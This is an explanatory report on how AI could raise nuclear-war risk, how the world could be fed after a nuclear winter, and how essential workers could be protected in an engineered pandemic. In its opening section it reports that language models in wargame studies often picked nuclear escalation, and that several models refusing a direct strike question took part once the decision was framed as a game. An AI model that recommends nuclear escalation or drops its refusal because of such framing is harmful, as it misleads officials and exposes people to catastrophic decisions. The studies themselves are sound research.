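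The rules of a game can affect models' choices even more. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a strategy game that models can win by several routes, including a nuclear one. All 18 matches under the early rules ended in a nuclear victory. After the designers made conventional conquest easier, 28 of 36 matches still ended that way. The way a question is framed also matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models. Several refused to answer a direct question about launching a strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

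For an official seeking advice, the models' inconsistency may be a bigger problem than their average aggression. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which an official who asked only once could not know.

These studies are weak evidence of what real leaders would do. Neither gave the same task to people. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. But that game had no nuclear options, and experts in a game don't face real deaths either. To find out whether AI advice makes war more likely, researchers would have to compare the decisions of people who receive it with those of people who don't.

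### Less time to decide

Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and decide how to respond. According to the AI Frontiers article, hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI-enabled controls to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could reduce this to less than ten minutes. People under such pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, advisers proposed many of the most dangerous options in the first days, but had time to drop them.

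Faster analysis by AI could in principle give leaders more time to think. The Federation of American Scientists expects competition to work against this, because a government that pauses to check may look weak or fear losing the advantage of moving first. At the roundtable that informed its report on nuclear risks, one panellist argued that slow decisions can calm a crisis by giving diplomats time to talk.

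Short warning of an attack is most dangerous when leaders believe they must launch before the first warheads land. Leaders who are confident their submarines would survive can wait, so the danger depends heavily on whether AI undermines that confidence.

### Finding the weapons meant to strike back

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider how a country whose AI could disable a rival's arsenal could threaten nuclear attack without fear of reprisal. They cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a superintelligence might locate the weapons with advanced sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They aren't convinced that it could, partly because the weapons are old, simple and not networked.

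Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are more confident that deterrence will hold. They told 80,000 Hours that AI might find nuclear submarines by combining sonar, magnetic readings and satellite images of faint wakes, perhaps with help from underwater drones. But the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and the submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

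Missiles on trucks are easier to find, because AI is good at picking out patterns in satellite images, but their owners can counter this cheaply with measures such as decoys and netting over roads. Decoys also make missile defence harder, because an attacker can add them more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors. The effect of a cyberattack on command networks is harder to assess, but it might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed.

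An attacker would have to defeat nearly all of these at once, without a rehearsal. If it had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 submarines and launchers, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all, and a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Some strategists, including many in the US government, would still see value in destroying most of a rival's arsenal, because losing two cities to retaliation would be much less bad than losing twenty.

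AI could make war more likely even if it never makes a perfect first strike possible. A country that fears losing its arsenal may build more warheads, drive its mobile launchers faster or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Goldstein and Salib add that it might build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. All of these measures make retaliation more certain, but they also make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are confident in deterrence, but they accept that AI could endanger nuclear stability in this way.

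They also worry about temporary gaps in a country's defences. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike. AI could open another such gap by helping a country interpret intelligence it already had. Rivals might not notice, because they would see no new sensors or missile bases.

### Attacking before a rival takes the lead

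A state might also start a war because it expected to lose everything if it waited. Cotton-Barratt makes this argument in *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, where "takeoff" means a period when AI automates research and technology advances much faster. The leading country could promise not to dominate the others, but it would have little reason to keep its word once nobody could punish it. A rival that foresaw this might attack while it still could, even though both sides would have preferred a deal.

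For this to lead to nuclear war, the weaker state would have to see the lead coming, believe that it would be permanent, and believe that attacking would prevent it. It would also have to prefer the likely retaliation to coming second, which is the hardest condition to meet. Winter-Levy points out that leaders know what nuclear war looks like but can't be sure that losing an AI race would be as bad.

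Goldstein and Salib's argument supports the same conclusion as long as arsenals remain usable. A country that lost the race might no longer be able to project military force around the world, but it could still deter an invasion. The American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times larger than North Korea's, but this has not given the US control over North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. The US also had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but did not use it to attack the Soviet Union.

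Some evidence suggests that governments see AI as decisive. The US National Security Strategy states that AI "will decide the future", and American commentators called the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a "Sputnik moment". Such language shows alarm, but that falls far short of a willingness to launch missiles.

A more plausible path begins with a smaller attack. The Federation of American Scientists expects that fear of a competitor gaining a permanent lead could tempt states to disrupt its AI infrastructure. If the attackers also hit sensors or command posts that serve both conventional and nuclear forces, the victim might think a nuclear strike was coming.

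### Change that outpaces diplomacy

Cotton-Barratt describes two ways rapid change could end a peace. New weapons might leave no arrangement that every side had an interest in keeping. Or such an arrangement might exist, but leaders might fail to find it or trust it in time. Secret research would make both problems worse, because each country would know less about what the others could do. AI might also mean that dictators no longer needed other people's support, which would remove one restraint on those willing to start a war.

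Leaders have misjudged new technology before. Before the First World War, many believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, which encouraged them to move quickly. In the 1950s, Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles. AI is harder to assess than bombers or missiles, because satellite images can't show what a model is able to do.

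This mechanism requires military technology to change faster than governments can adapt. Winter-Levy notes that armed forces usually take much longer to adopt an invention than researchers take to produce it. This delay would slow an attacker as well as a defender, which makes sudden dominance less likely even if AI advances quickly.

Cotton-Barratt argues that AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war is a concern even if nobody can predict whether AI will raise or lower that risk. If AI is equally likely to raise the annual risk tenfold or cut it to a tenth, the average is about five times the present risk. AI could help to inspect weapons or negotiate treaties, but *AI takeoff and nuclear war* predicts that the dangers will arrive before people trust such tools enough to use them.

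### What governments could do

The Federation of American Scientists sets out policy options without claiming that its roundtable participants endorsed them. Under these options, the US would keep AI away from launch authority and tightly limit the role of tools that advise on nuclear decisions. It would test people and AI together, under realistic conditions, for false alarms and manipulation by an enemy. It would start with lower-risk uses such as maintenance, and require a new review before moving a tool into a more sensitive role.

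These options mainly address false warnings, bad advice and haste. They would do little to stop a state from attacking because it feared it was about to lose its arsenal or the AI race. To prevent such an attack, Cotton-Barratt proposes early agreements to share the power that AI brings, so that no nuclear state comes to see war as its best option. Winter-Levy and Lalwani want governments to look for weaknesses in their nuclear systems that AI could exploit, and to be careful about declaring that they must win a race.

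### How much of the risk food could reach

Let *w* be the share of AI's extinction risk that runs through a nuclear war that some people initially survive. Let *f* be the fraction of those extinctions that emergency food would prevent. Food then reduces the extinction risk from AI by

*w* × *f*,

which can never be more than *w*. The share *w* leaves out wars in which a hostile AI goes on to hunt down the survivors, because food would not save them.

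Neither the alarmed writers nor the doubters give a numerical estimate of *w*. Cotton-Barratt is unsure whether the biggest danger from AI is nuclear war, misaligned AI or permanent totalitarian rule, but expects many people to survive a nuclear war.

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but only about a fifth as likely to cause extinction. The table uses their forecasts to give a possible range for the risk from nuclear wars that AI helps start. It assumes that AI is responsible for either a tenth or half of the nuclear risk, and that the forecasters had not already counted those wars under AI.

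| Part of nuclear risk due to AI | Nuclear wars as a share of all AI catastrophes | Nuclear wars as a share of AI extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 2% |
| 50% | 48% | 9% |

If AI is responsible for half of the nuclear risk, nearly half of all AI catastrophes are nuclear wars, and emergency food could save many lives in those wars. But even if it prevented extinction after every nuclear war, it would reduce the extinction risk from AI by only 9%.

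## Whether people could be fed after the sun is dimmed or industry stops

Emergency food would save people after a nuclear war only if producers could make enough of it before existing stocks ran out. The difficulty would depend on how far harvests fell, which would depend on how much smoke from burning cities reached the upper atmosphere.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion can ignite buildings and vegetation kilometres away. If there is enough fuel, the fires may merge into a firestorm, and the rising hot air carries soot upwards. Rain clears soot from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years, absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach the ground. The land below becomes darker, colder and drier, and crops fail even in countries that took no part in the war.

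The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested, reviews the evidence for each link in this chain. The committee did no modelling of its own. It found uncertainty at every step, especially in how the fires would behave and how societies would react. Modern cities contain different materials from cities that burned in the past, and nobody knows how well rubble burns. The committee also thought that many earlier studies assumed too large a war. It thought a country was more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it, and the largest of its four suggested scenarios involves 2,000 warheads. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the academies want researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes.

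Most studies find that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole world, but they differ on whether city fires would lift that much soot so high. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally doubt it. Ross suspects the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a first strike looks less attractive if its smoke would ruin the attacker's own harvests. But Ross thinks neither side has been politically neutral, and motives aren't evidence of how much soot a burning city produces. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

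Most research on emergency food starts from a severe case, in which 150 Tg (150 million tonnes) of soot enters the stratosphere. *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) describes a war between Russia and the United States that begins in May, with 4,400 explosions over cities. By the end of the second year, the world's croplands are on average 16°C colder and get 85% less sunlight and 68% less rain and snow. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that this much soot would cut world crop production by 89% and starve 75% of humanity. The effects could last 10 to 15 years.

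This war uses more than twice as many warheads as the academies' largest scenario, and every one of them hits a city, so it is more useful as a severe test of the food supply than as a forecast. The smaller cases are still serious, since a war between India and Pakistan that produced 37 Tg of soot could cool the land by up to 8°C.

### What people could eat

The quickest source of extra food is the crops that people now grow for other purposes. Farm animals eat 36% of the world's crop calories, and another 9% goes to uses such as biofuel, according to *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025). A chicken needs about eight calories of feed for each calorie of food it provides, and cattle need more than thirty. If people ate all of these crops, the available calories would rise by about 70%, enough to feed four billion more people. The maize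 that the US turned into fuel in 2022 could have fed 600 million people. Slaughterhouses can't kill animals much faster than they do now, so the simplest way to save feed is to stop breeding animals that depend on it. Cattle could still eat grass and crop residues, which people can't digest.

Redirecting crops would not be enough in the 150 Tg case. Rivers and colleagues add five other sources of food.

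**Cool-tolerant crops** need the least new equipment. Farmers in the tropics would grow more potatoes, wheat, sugar beet and rapeseed in place of crops such as maize and rice. Harvests would begin to rise after about ten months. In the coldest year, the switch would raise crop production from 11% to 17% of its normal level. Farmers in the tropical highlands already grow cool-tolerant crops, but others would need the right seed and would have to learn how to grow them.

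**Simple plastic-covered greenhouses** would keep tropical crops about 3.5°C warmer than outdoors, which should raise yields by around 44%. The model includes up to 190 million hectares of greenhouses, nearly the area of Mexico. Construction could start after two months, but greenhouse crops cost more than most alternatives.

**Seaweed** grows on ropes at sea and tolerates cold water and weak light. In the model, farm construction starts after one month and then covers about 2,100 square kilometres a day. Seaweed farms in the South China Sea grew from 0.13 hectares in 2000 to 1,500 hectares in 2011. The model adds 140 times that 2011 area every day. This would require 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, about 300 times the 2016 production rate, though the world already produces enough of the raw plastic. Workers would also have to dry the harvest in cold, damp air. The model limits seaweed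 to 10% of the diet because of its iodine content and because it is hard to digest.

**Sugar from wood** is cheap and quick to produce. Factories remove the lignin that stiffens the wood and split the remaining cellulose into simple sugars. Paper mills already handle wood on a large scale, so the model assumes that two-thirds of the world's mills switch to sugar, starting after two months. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, estimates that conversion would cost about $710 per tonne of annual sugar capacity. By converting paper mills, breweries and ethanol plants, the US could in theory produce 52% of its calories this way. Richards thinks three months' worth of food in a year is more realistic.

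**Protein from gas** comes from bacteria that live on methane, the main component of natural gas. Factories grow them in steel tanks with mineral nutrients, then heat and dry the cells. Producers already sell the result as animal feed, and people could eat it after further processing. The largest proposed gas-fed plants would make 100,000 tonnes a year, compared with the 75,000 tonnes that an Imperial Chemical Industries plant in Britain could once make from methanol. Richards estimates that each 100,000-tonne plant would cost about $753 million. Per tonne of annual capacity, that is around ten times the cost of converting a paper mill to make sugar, but the bacteria provide protein and some vitamins, which sugar lacks.

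### How many people the model feeds

Rivers and colleagues work for the most part at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe. Their computer model decides, month by month for ten years, what people eat and what they save for later. It looks for the plan that leaves the hungriest month as well supplied as possible. In symbols, it maximises

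the minimum over all months *m* of (food available in *m*) / (food needed in *m*).

Each person needs 2,100 kilocalories (kcal) per day. A result of 50% means that in the worst month there is enough food for half the population, and the model assumes that the other half gets nothing.

If food trade stops and nobody adapts, the result is 15%. The table shows the results as people adapt. Each row includes the measures in the rows above it.

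| Measures | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste; biofuel crops redirected after 6 months and feed after 12 | 29% | 52% |
| Stocks rationed over the coldest years; people fed before animals | 51% | 69% |
| All five new food sources | 68% | 109% |

The new foods add 17 percentage points without trade and 40 with it. This is partly because, without trade, one country's surplus can't make up for another's shortage. A country with a long coastline might grow more seaweed than its people could eat, while its inland neighbour starved. The new foods could also come too late. Nigeria harvests late in the year and keeps small stocks, so without trade it would run short in the first six months, before most of them arrived.

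Much of the improvement comes from organisation. Without trade, the measures in the first two rows raise the result by 36 points, about twice as much as the new foods. A government that wanted to prepare cheaply could therefore start with laws on rationing, animal feed and biofuel. García Martínez and colleagues suggest flexible biofuel quotas, so that fuel producers would stop buying grain when it became scarce.

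Rivers and colleagues call their results an upper bound on the number of people who would survive the famine. The model leaves out bomb damage, continued fighting, hoarding, food riots and economic collapse. It also assumes that someone spends $30 million to $300 million beforehand on research and pilot plants. Other simplifications make the results too pessimistic. The model leaves out mushrooms, insects and leaf protein as foods, and it assumes that the entire 2020 population survives the war itself and needs food.

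### When the new food would have to arrive

Figures from Rivers and colleagues allow a rough calorie budget for the world. Crops now supply about 5,500 kcal per person per day before waste, including those used for feed and fuel. After an 89% fall, about 600 would remain. Rivers and colleagues estimate that the food stored worldwide in May would last everyone 12 months at 2,100 kcal a day. The table spreads those stocks over the 53 months when food would be scarcest.

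| Source | kcal per person per day |
|---|---|
| Remaining harvest | 600 |
| Extra harvest from cool-tolerant crops | 350 |
| Seaweed, at its 10% limit | 210 |
| Stocks | 475 |
| Still missing | 465 |
| Total | 2,100 |

Greenhouses, sugar made from wood, protein made from gas, fish, meat and milk would have to supply the missing 465 kcal, a little over a fifth of the diet. That is a lot of food, but far less than would be needed to replace agriculture altogether. The budget doesn't account for waste or the time it takes to build everything.

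How long people could wait for new food sources depends on how much food is in storage. Suppose harvests immediately fell to 600 kcal per person a day, which is somewhat pessimistic for the first year. Each person would then draw 1,500 kcal a day from storage, and a 12-month stock would run out in the seventeenth month, well after cool-tolerant crops arrived. But García Martínez and colleagues, citing a 2014 estimate, put the world's stocks at only about six months. Those stocks would run out in the ninth month, just before the new crops began to help.

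Delay in deciding what to do about livestock could do as much damage as having small food stocks. Farm animals now eat about 2,000 kcal per person per day of food that people could eat. Over a year, that is nearly as many calories as all the food in store. If farmers kept feeding them this much, even the 12-month stock would run out in the eighth month.

Richards studied a harsher case, in which every crop in the world dies at once and none will grow again. The US has to feed itself without trade, with its factories and population unharmed. Richards considers such a sudden and total loss unrealistic, but the case shows how quickly industry could take over food production from farms.

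American food stocks vary widely over the year because farmers harvest maize and soya in the autumn. If food were strictly rationed and people ate the crops meant for animals, the stocks held in December would last almost 70 months, and those held in September 21 or 22. Extra fishing and sugar made from wood could extend the September supply to about 26 months, if the disaster spared fish and left usable wood.

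To replace farming entirely, the US would need more than 700 gas-protein plants. Richards estimates they would cost $530 billion in total, about 1.9% of US GDP. They would use 16% of the country's natural gas and 6% of its electricity, so fuel is unlikely to be the limit. The greater problem is the time needed to design the plants, order equipment, and build and test them. Richards worked out schedules with Synonym Bio, a company that helps to develop such factories. The table shows how those schedules would fit a disaster in September.

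| How the plants are built | Months needed | Stocks last 22 months | Stocks and stopgaps last 26 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency pace, after earlier plants | 22.4 | 0.4 short | 3.6 to spare |
| Emergency pace, first of their kind | 28.8 | 6.8 short | 2.8 short |
| Normal pace, after earlier plants | 42 | 20 short | 16 short |
| Normal pace, first of their kind | 50 | 28 short | 24 short |

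All four schedules would finish in time after a December disaster, but after a September one only the fastest might, unless rations were cut. To make 22 months of food last 28.8 months, the government would have to cut the daily ration from 2,100 kcal to about 1,600. Experience with one full-size plant would save more than six months in an emergency, which is a strong reason to build one in advance.

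Even the emergency schedules may be optimistic, because they come from estimates for a single plant, and seven hundred projects would compete for the same engineers, tanks and centrifuges. Richards expects most other countries to find the task harder than the US, which has unusually large stocks and varied industry.

### Whether food would still cross borders

Trade makes the difference between 68% and 109% in Rivers and colleagues' model, which treats trade as all or nothing. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) studied partial losses of trade. They mapped the 2022 trade in wheat, maize, rice and soya, which together provide about 60% of the world's calories. They then cut each country's exports in proportion to its lost harvest, so a country that lost 30% of its wheat would export 30% less wheat.

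With 37 Tg of soot, most countries lose between half and all of their food imports. The cold damages crops most in the north, where several of the largest exporters are, including the US, Canada and Russia. Australia is the only major wheat exporter left, so the world wheat trade would practically end if it stopped selling. With 150 Tg, food imports almost cease for most countries. Removing the warring countries from the trade network makes little further difference, because the cold has already ruined the harvests they would have exported.

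The actual losses could easily be greater. A government that lost 30% of its harvest might ban exports entirely instead of cutting them by 30%. Several governments banned exports during far milder shocks, including the rice crisis of 2007–08, the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The losses could also be smaller, because the simulation leaves out new trade routes and new foods. Rivers and colleagues think some trade might survive because Argentina and Australia would still have food to sell, and because countries could exchange food now for a promise of food later. But they expect most food trade to stop unless governments have agreed beforehand to keep it going, so the 109% result depends as much on such agreements as on technology.

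### If industry stops as well

Factories for sugar and protein cannot make food without electricity. Industry could stop across much of the world because of nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a solar storm, a coordinated cyberattack, a pandemic that kept people away from work, or a wide shutdown ordered to halt a rogue AI.

Under normal sunlight, crops would still grow without artificial fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, though less well. García Martínez and colleagues report estimated losses of 35% for rice, 37% for wheat, 41% for soya and 48% for maize. After accounting for waste, the world now grows about 191% of the calories people need at minimum, so a loss of around 40% would leave about 115%. That could in principle feed everyone if the crops went to people rather than animals.

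Getting food to people would be the harder task. Modern farms lie far from the cities they feed, and lorries, mills and cold stores all need fuel or power. Jehn and colleagues find that most countries would lose 25–50% of their food imports through lower harvests alone, but they don't model the loss of transport, which they accept could make an industrial collapse worse than a loss of sunlight. Possible remedies include fitting ships with sails and running engines on gas from wood. For a planner concerned about cyberattacks or shutdowns, stocks close to where people live would probably do more good than plans for protein factories.

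A large nuclear war could both dim the sun and stop industry. Jehn and colleagues calculate that many countries would then lose 70–100% of their food imports. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, even a limited nuclear exchange could set off failures in water, power and finance far from any explosion. After such failures, several of the foods that work best in the cold would be unavailable. Isolated groups could grow oyster mushrooms on logs, but Richards calculates that feeding the whole US this way would take roughly 10 to 20 times the wood the country now harvests in a year.

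### Enough calories, but not enough vitamins

People can get enough energy from food and still be starved of particular nutrients. García Martínez and colleagues cite a 2022 study that put together adequate diets from resilient foods, but such diets may cost too much. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (Asal, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) looked for the best diets that people in low-income countries could buy for less than $1 a day after a severe loss of sunlight.

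None of these diets was balanced. In the first period they lacked vitamins A, C, D and E, two B vitamins, calcium, zinc, iodine and selenium. Later they had enough vitamin A, vitamin C, calcium and iodine, but too little vitamin B12 and several other nutrients. Seaweed and microbial protein contain many of the missing nutrients, but people probably couldn't eat large amounts of them without extensive processing. Asal and colleagues conclude that, to prevent widespread starvation, low-income countries would need either substantial food aid as well as trade, or the ability to produce resilient foods themselves.

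A result of 109% in the trade model means that the world has enough calories, but people who can't afford them may still die. The poorest people would be asking for help from governments that were struggling to feed their own citizens.

### How far to trust the optimism

Some historical evidence suggests that societies can change what they eat quickly. During the Second World War, farmers in Britain, Belgium and the Netherlands moved from livestock and cash crops to staples, and Britain's poorest people ate better under rationing than they had before. Industry has adapted quickly too. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a Ford car-parts factory switched to making ventilators within a month and made 50,000 within five months. These examples show that governments and firms can act fast when the rest of the economy is working. Wartime Britain still imported food, and Ford could buy parts. After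 a nuclear war, every country would need the same equipment at once, and some suppliers would no longer exist.

People have more practical experience with some of these foods than with others. Farmers know how to grow potatoes, and companies already make protein from gas for animal feed, but no one has covered a tenth of the world's cropland with greenhouses or converted most of the world's paper mills to make sugar. ALLFED has a growth-chamber experiment on crop yields under simulated nuclear winter, but it can't show whether millions of farmers would get seed and instructions in time. Damage to the ozone layer would also expose crops to more ultraviolet light, and *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) notes that few studies have examined how this would affect plants in a nuclear winter.

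The research also comes from a small group of people. David Denkenberger, an engineer who works with ALLFED, co-wrote the optimisation model, the trade study, the review of resilient foods and the nutrition study, and he commented on drafts of Richards's report. The results may still be right, and the assumptions and some of the code are public. But because the four papers share an author and many inputs, they shouldn't be counted as independent confirmations of each other. We would learn more from a government trial of converting one paper mill, or of planning one month of national rationing, than from another model.

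In the 150 Tg case, redirected feed, rationing and cool-tolerant crops could probably save a very large number of people wherever a government still functioned, but feeding everyone would require almost all the favourable assumptions to hold at once. In a smaller war, or if the weapons laboratories are right about soot, the food shortage would be much less severe.

### Why so deadly a famine might leave survivors

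Even the worst result in Rivers and colleagues' model, 15%, would leave enough food for more than a billion people. If that food were shared equally, each person would get about 315 kcal a day and everyone would starve. But some countries would have far more food than others, and as people died, more would remain for each survivor. A famine caused by cold therefore tends to leave some survivors.

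García Martínez and colleagues report that New Zealand, Australia and Uruguay might be able to feed their populations in the 150 Tg case without redirecting animal feed to people. Brazil, Paraguay and Argentina could feed theirs several times over if they did redirect it. Surviving there would still depend on fuel, order and peace, and hungry neighbours might try to take the food. If only one in a hundred of the people in the 15% case survived these problems, more than 11 million people would remain.

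The atmospheric scientist Brian Toon appears less reassured. In CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement for an October 2026 lecture, he writes that deaths from environmental damage and social breakdown could approach the planet's population. He compares the effects with those of the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which wiped out about 75% of known species, though he describes that event as more extreme. He also says these deaths are difficult to predict. Climate models can't set a firm limit on the toll because it depends so heavily on what people do.

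Extinction would probably require a second catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a hostile AI, that reached the regions still able to farm. In most nuclear winters, emergency food would save people where harvests failed, but humanity's survival would depend more on those regions that needed the least help. Emergency food could still make recovery more likely by keeping more countries intact, along with their engineers and factories.

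In Richards's case of a world without any crops, remote farmers and islanders would lose their advantage, because small groups without industry would have very few ways to make food. People in countries with large grain stores, natural gas and factories that can turn the gas into food would have the best chance of surviving.

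## Whether essential workers could keep working through an engineered pandemic

Farms, power stations and protein factories need people to run them. If a disease were frightening enough to keep those people at home, many others could die without catching it. Planners therefore want to protect these workers.

### How absence can kill

People miss work in a pandemic because they are ill, in quarantine, looking after relatives or afraid. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014–16, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12% nationally and by up to 25% in the worst-affected districts. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) attributes the fall largely to fear of infection, citing the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Ebola kills a large share of the people it infects, but it reached far fewer people than Covid-19 or influenza.

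Liberian rice farming relies on manual labour, so a mechanised country might lose less of its harvest. US agricultural production fell by only 2.6% in 2020. But meat processing fell by 40% at its worst, because workers stood close together and had to shout over the noise. The most vulnerable part of a rich country's food supply may therefore be its processing plants.

Specialists who are hard to replace are another weak point. Power-station operators share a control room, so one infection can send a whole shift into quarantine. Mulhall and colleagues report that an energy company without a good plan could run out of operators in a few weeks. Suppose a control room has ten operators and needs seven each day. If each has an independent 40% chance of being absent, the room is short-staffed on 62% of days. Lowering that chance to 20% reduces the figure to 12%. Even imperfect protection could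 therefore make a large difference, although quarantine makes absences less independent than this example assumes.

Failures in one service can cause failures in others. During the Covid-19 pandemic, staff shortages affected the work of a third of US water utilities. Without running water, people can't easily wash or stay at home, so more of them fall ill, including the workers who would restore the supply. A power cut would also stop many people from working remotely, which would bring more of them into contact with each other.

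No industrial country has collapsed in this way, and services mostly coped with Covid-19. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) describes two worse cases. In a "Wildfire" pandemic, a disease is so deadly and contagious that workers reasonably refuse to go to work. In a "Stealth" pandemic, a virus spreads with few symptoms and causes severe harm years later, as HIV does, so most people catch it before anyone detects it. Masks for vital workers directly address the first case, but they help in the second only after someone has detected the virus.

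### The four pillars

Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity programme at Coefficient Giving, a large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In October 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that there was a 1–3% chance, within our lifetimes, of a biological catastrophe that would threaten human survival. His estimate, which is a judgement rather than a calculation, is similar to the biorisk experts' forecast of extinction by engineered pathogens in the 2022 tournament, but at least a hundred times the superforecasters'.

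Most of his programme's budget goes to prevention, but he also proposed a back-up plan with "four pillars": protective equipment, clean indoor air, early detection and medicines. The plan starts from the fact that nobody can list every pathogen an attacker might make, but every pathogen has to get into a body to do harm, so a physical barrier can work against a disease that nobody has identified. The first three pillars would keep society running until scientists developed medicines or vaccines.

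Snyder-Beattie thought the first three might provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

| Pillar | Target for the end of 2027 | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | 30 million reusable masks in store for US workers, who could have them within 24 hours | Under $500 million |
| Clean indoor air | Tested instructions that ordinary people could use to make a building's air 1,000 to 100,000 times cleaner within two weeks | $5–10 million a year |
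| Early detection | Warning of any new pathogen at least a month before most people catch it | Under $100 million a year |

He set no such date for medicines. Attackers can design pathogens to resist known drugs, as Soviet scientists did with plague, so he expects researchers would have to develop a treatment after the outbreak began. He hopes AI will eventually make this very fast but doesn't want to rely on that.

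### Choosing a mask

A mask's protection factor is the concentration of particles outside it divided by the concentration inside. A factor of 100 means that 1% of particles get in. Snyder-Beattie compared five kinds of protection, with the daily cost spread over six months of use:

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price | Cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 |
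| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.50 |
| Elastomeric respirator | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–80 | $0.10–0.50 |
| Powered respirator, with a fan that blows in filtered air | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 | $5–15 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–10,000 | $50–100 |

He favours the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. It costs about as much per day as an N95 and usually protects better.

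Two such masks can protect much better than one. If an infected person's mask stops 99% of the particles they breathe out, and a colleague's mask stops 99% of those that remain, the colleague inhales

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

of the original amount. Snyder-Beattie thinks a 10,000-fold reduction would stop even measles. But many elastomeric respirators have a valve that releases breath unfiltered, in which case the infected person's mask contributes nothing and the combined factor is only 100. Suppose an unmasked worker would inhale 1,000 times the amount needed to cause infection during a shift. With valved masks the worker would still inhale ten times that amount, and with fully filtered masks a tenth of it. A planner should therefore check for valves before counting an old stock of respirators as protection.

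Estimates of how many Americans would need protection range from 12 million to 45 million. The target of 30 million masks for $500 million allows about $17 per mask. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* gives a typical price of $20 to $40, but Snyder-Beattie was reasonably confident that a simpler design made in bulk would cost $10.

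Shelf life also affects the cost. He told 80,000 Hours that the masks would keep for 20 years, but the Federation says that the facepiece often lasts 10 years in storage and the filters only five. The Federation estimates a cost of about $3 per worker per year, six times the $0.50 he gets by spreading the price of a $10 mask over 20 years. That is still far less than the $340 a day that the Federation estimates an infected employee can cost an employer.

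Disposable masks would run out quickly. In 2022 the US national stockpile held about 540 million N95s. The country has some 50 million essential workers, a broader group than vital workers, so one mask each per day would have used up the stock in less than 11 days. Supplying them for six months would take about nine billion masks. The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University adds that, in an emergency, the whole world would try to buy from the same few foreign suppliers.

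### How many good masks there are

Mulhall and colleagues, from ALLFED and the Oxford Biosecurity Group, estimated how many highly protective respirators Americans could find quickly and how many they would need in the first three months of an extreme pandemic. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range and records the spread of results.

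They counted elastomeric and powered respirators in national and hospital stockpiles, military gas masks, manufacturers' and shops' stocks, and equipment already in private workplaces. Some of these figures are fairly solid. For example, the national stockpile bought 375,000 elastomeric respirators in 2021 and gave away 96,000. Others are weak, because the hospital surveys date from 2012 and 2015 and manufacturers keep their production figures secret.

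The estimate of how many respirators would be needed starts from the 55 million Americans whom state orders classed as essential during the Covid-19 pandemic. The low estimate is 14 million workers, which assumes that shops and restaurants close, couriers deliver all food, and only a fifth of health workers come in. The high estimate is 45 million workers. The table shows how many respirators they would need, in millions.

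| | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Available from national, military and hospital stockpiles | 1.5 | 0.86–2.7 |
| Available from all sources | 7.1 | 4.2–12 |
| Needed for all vital workers | 33 | 16–65 |
| Needed to keep producing protective equipment | 0.27 | 0.11–0.66 |

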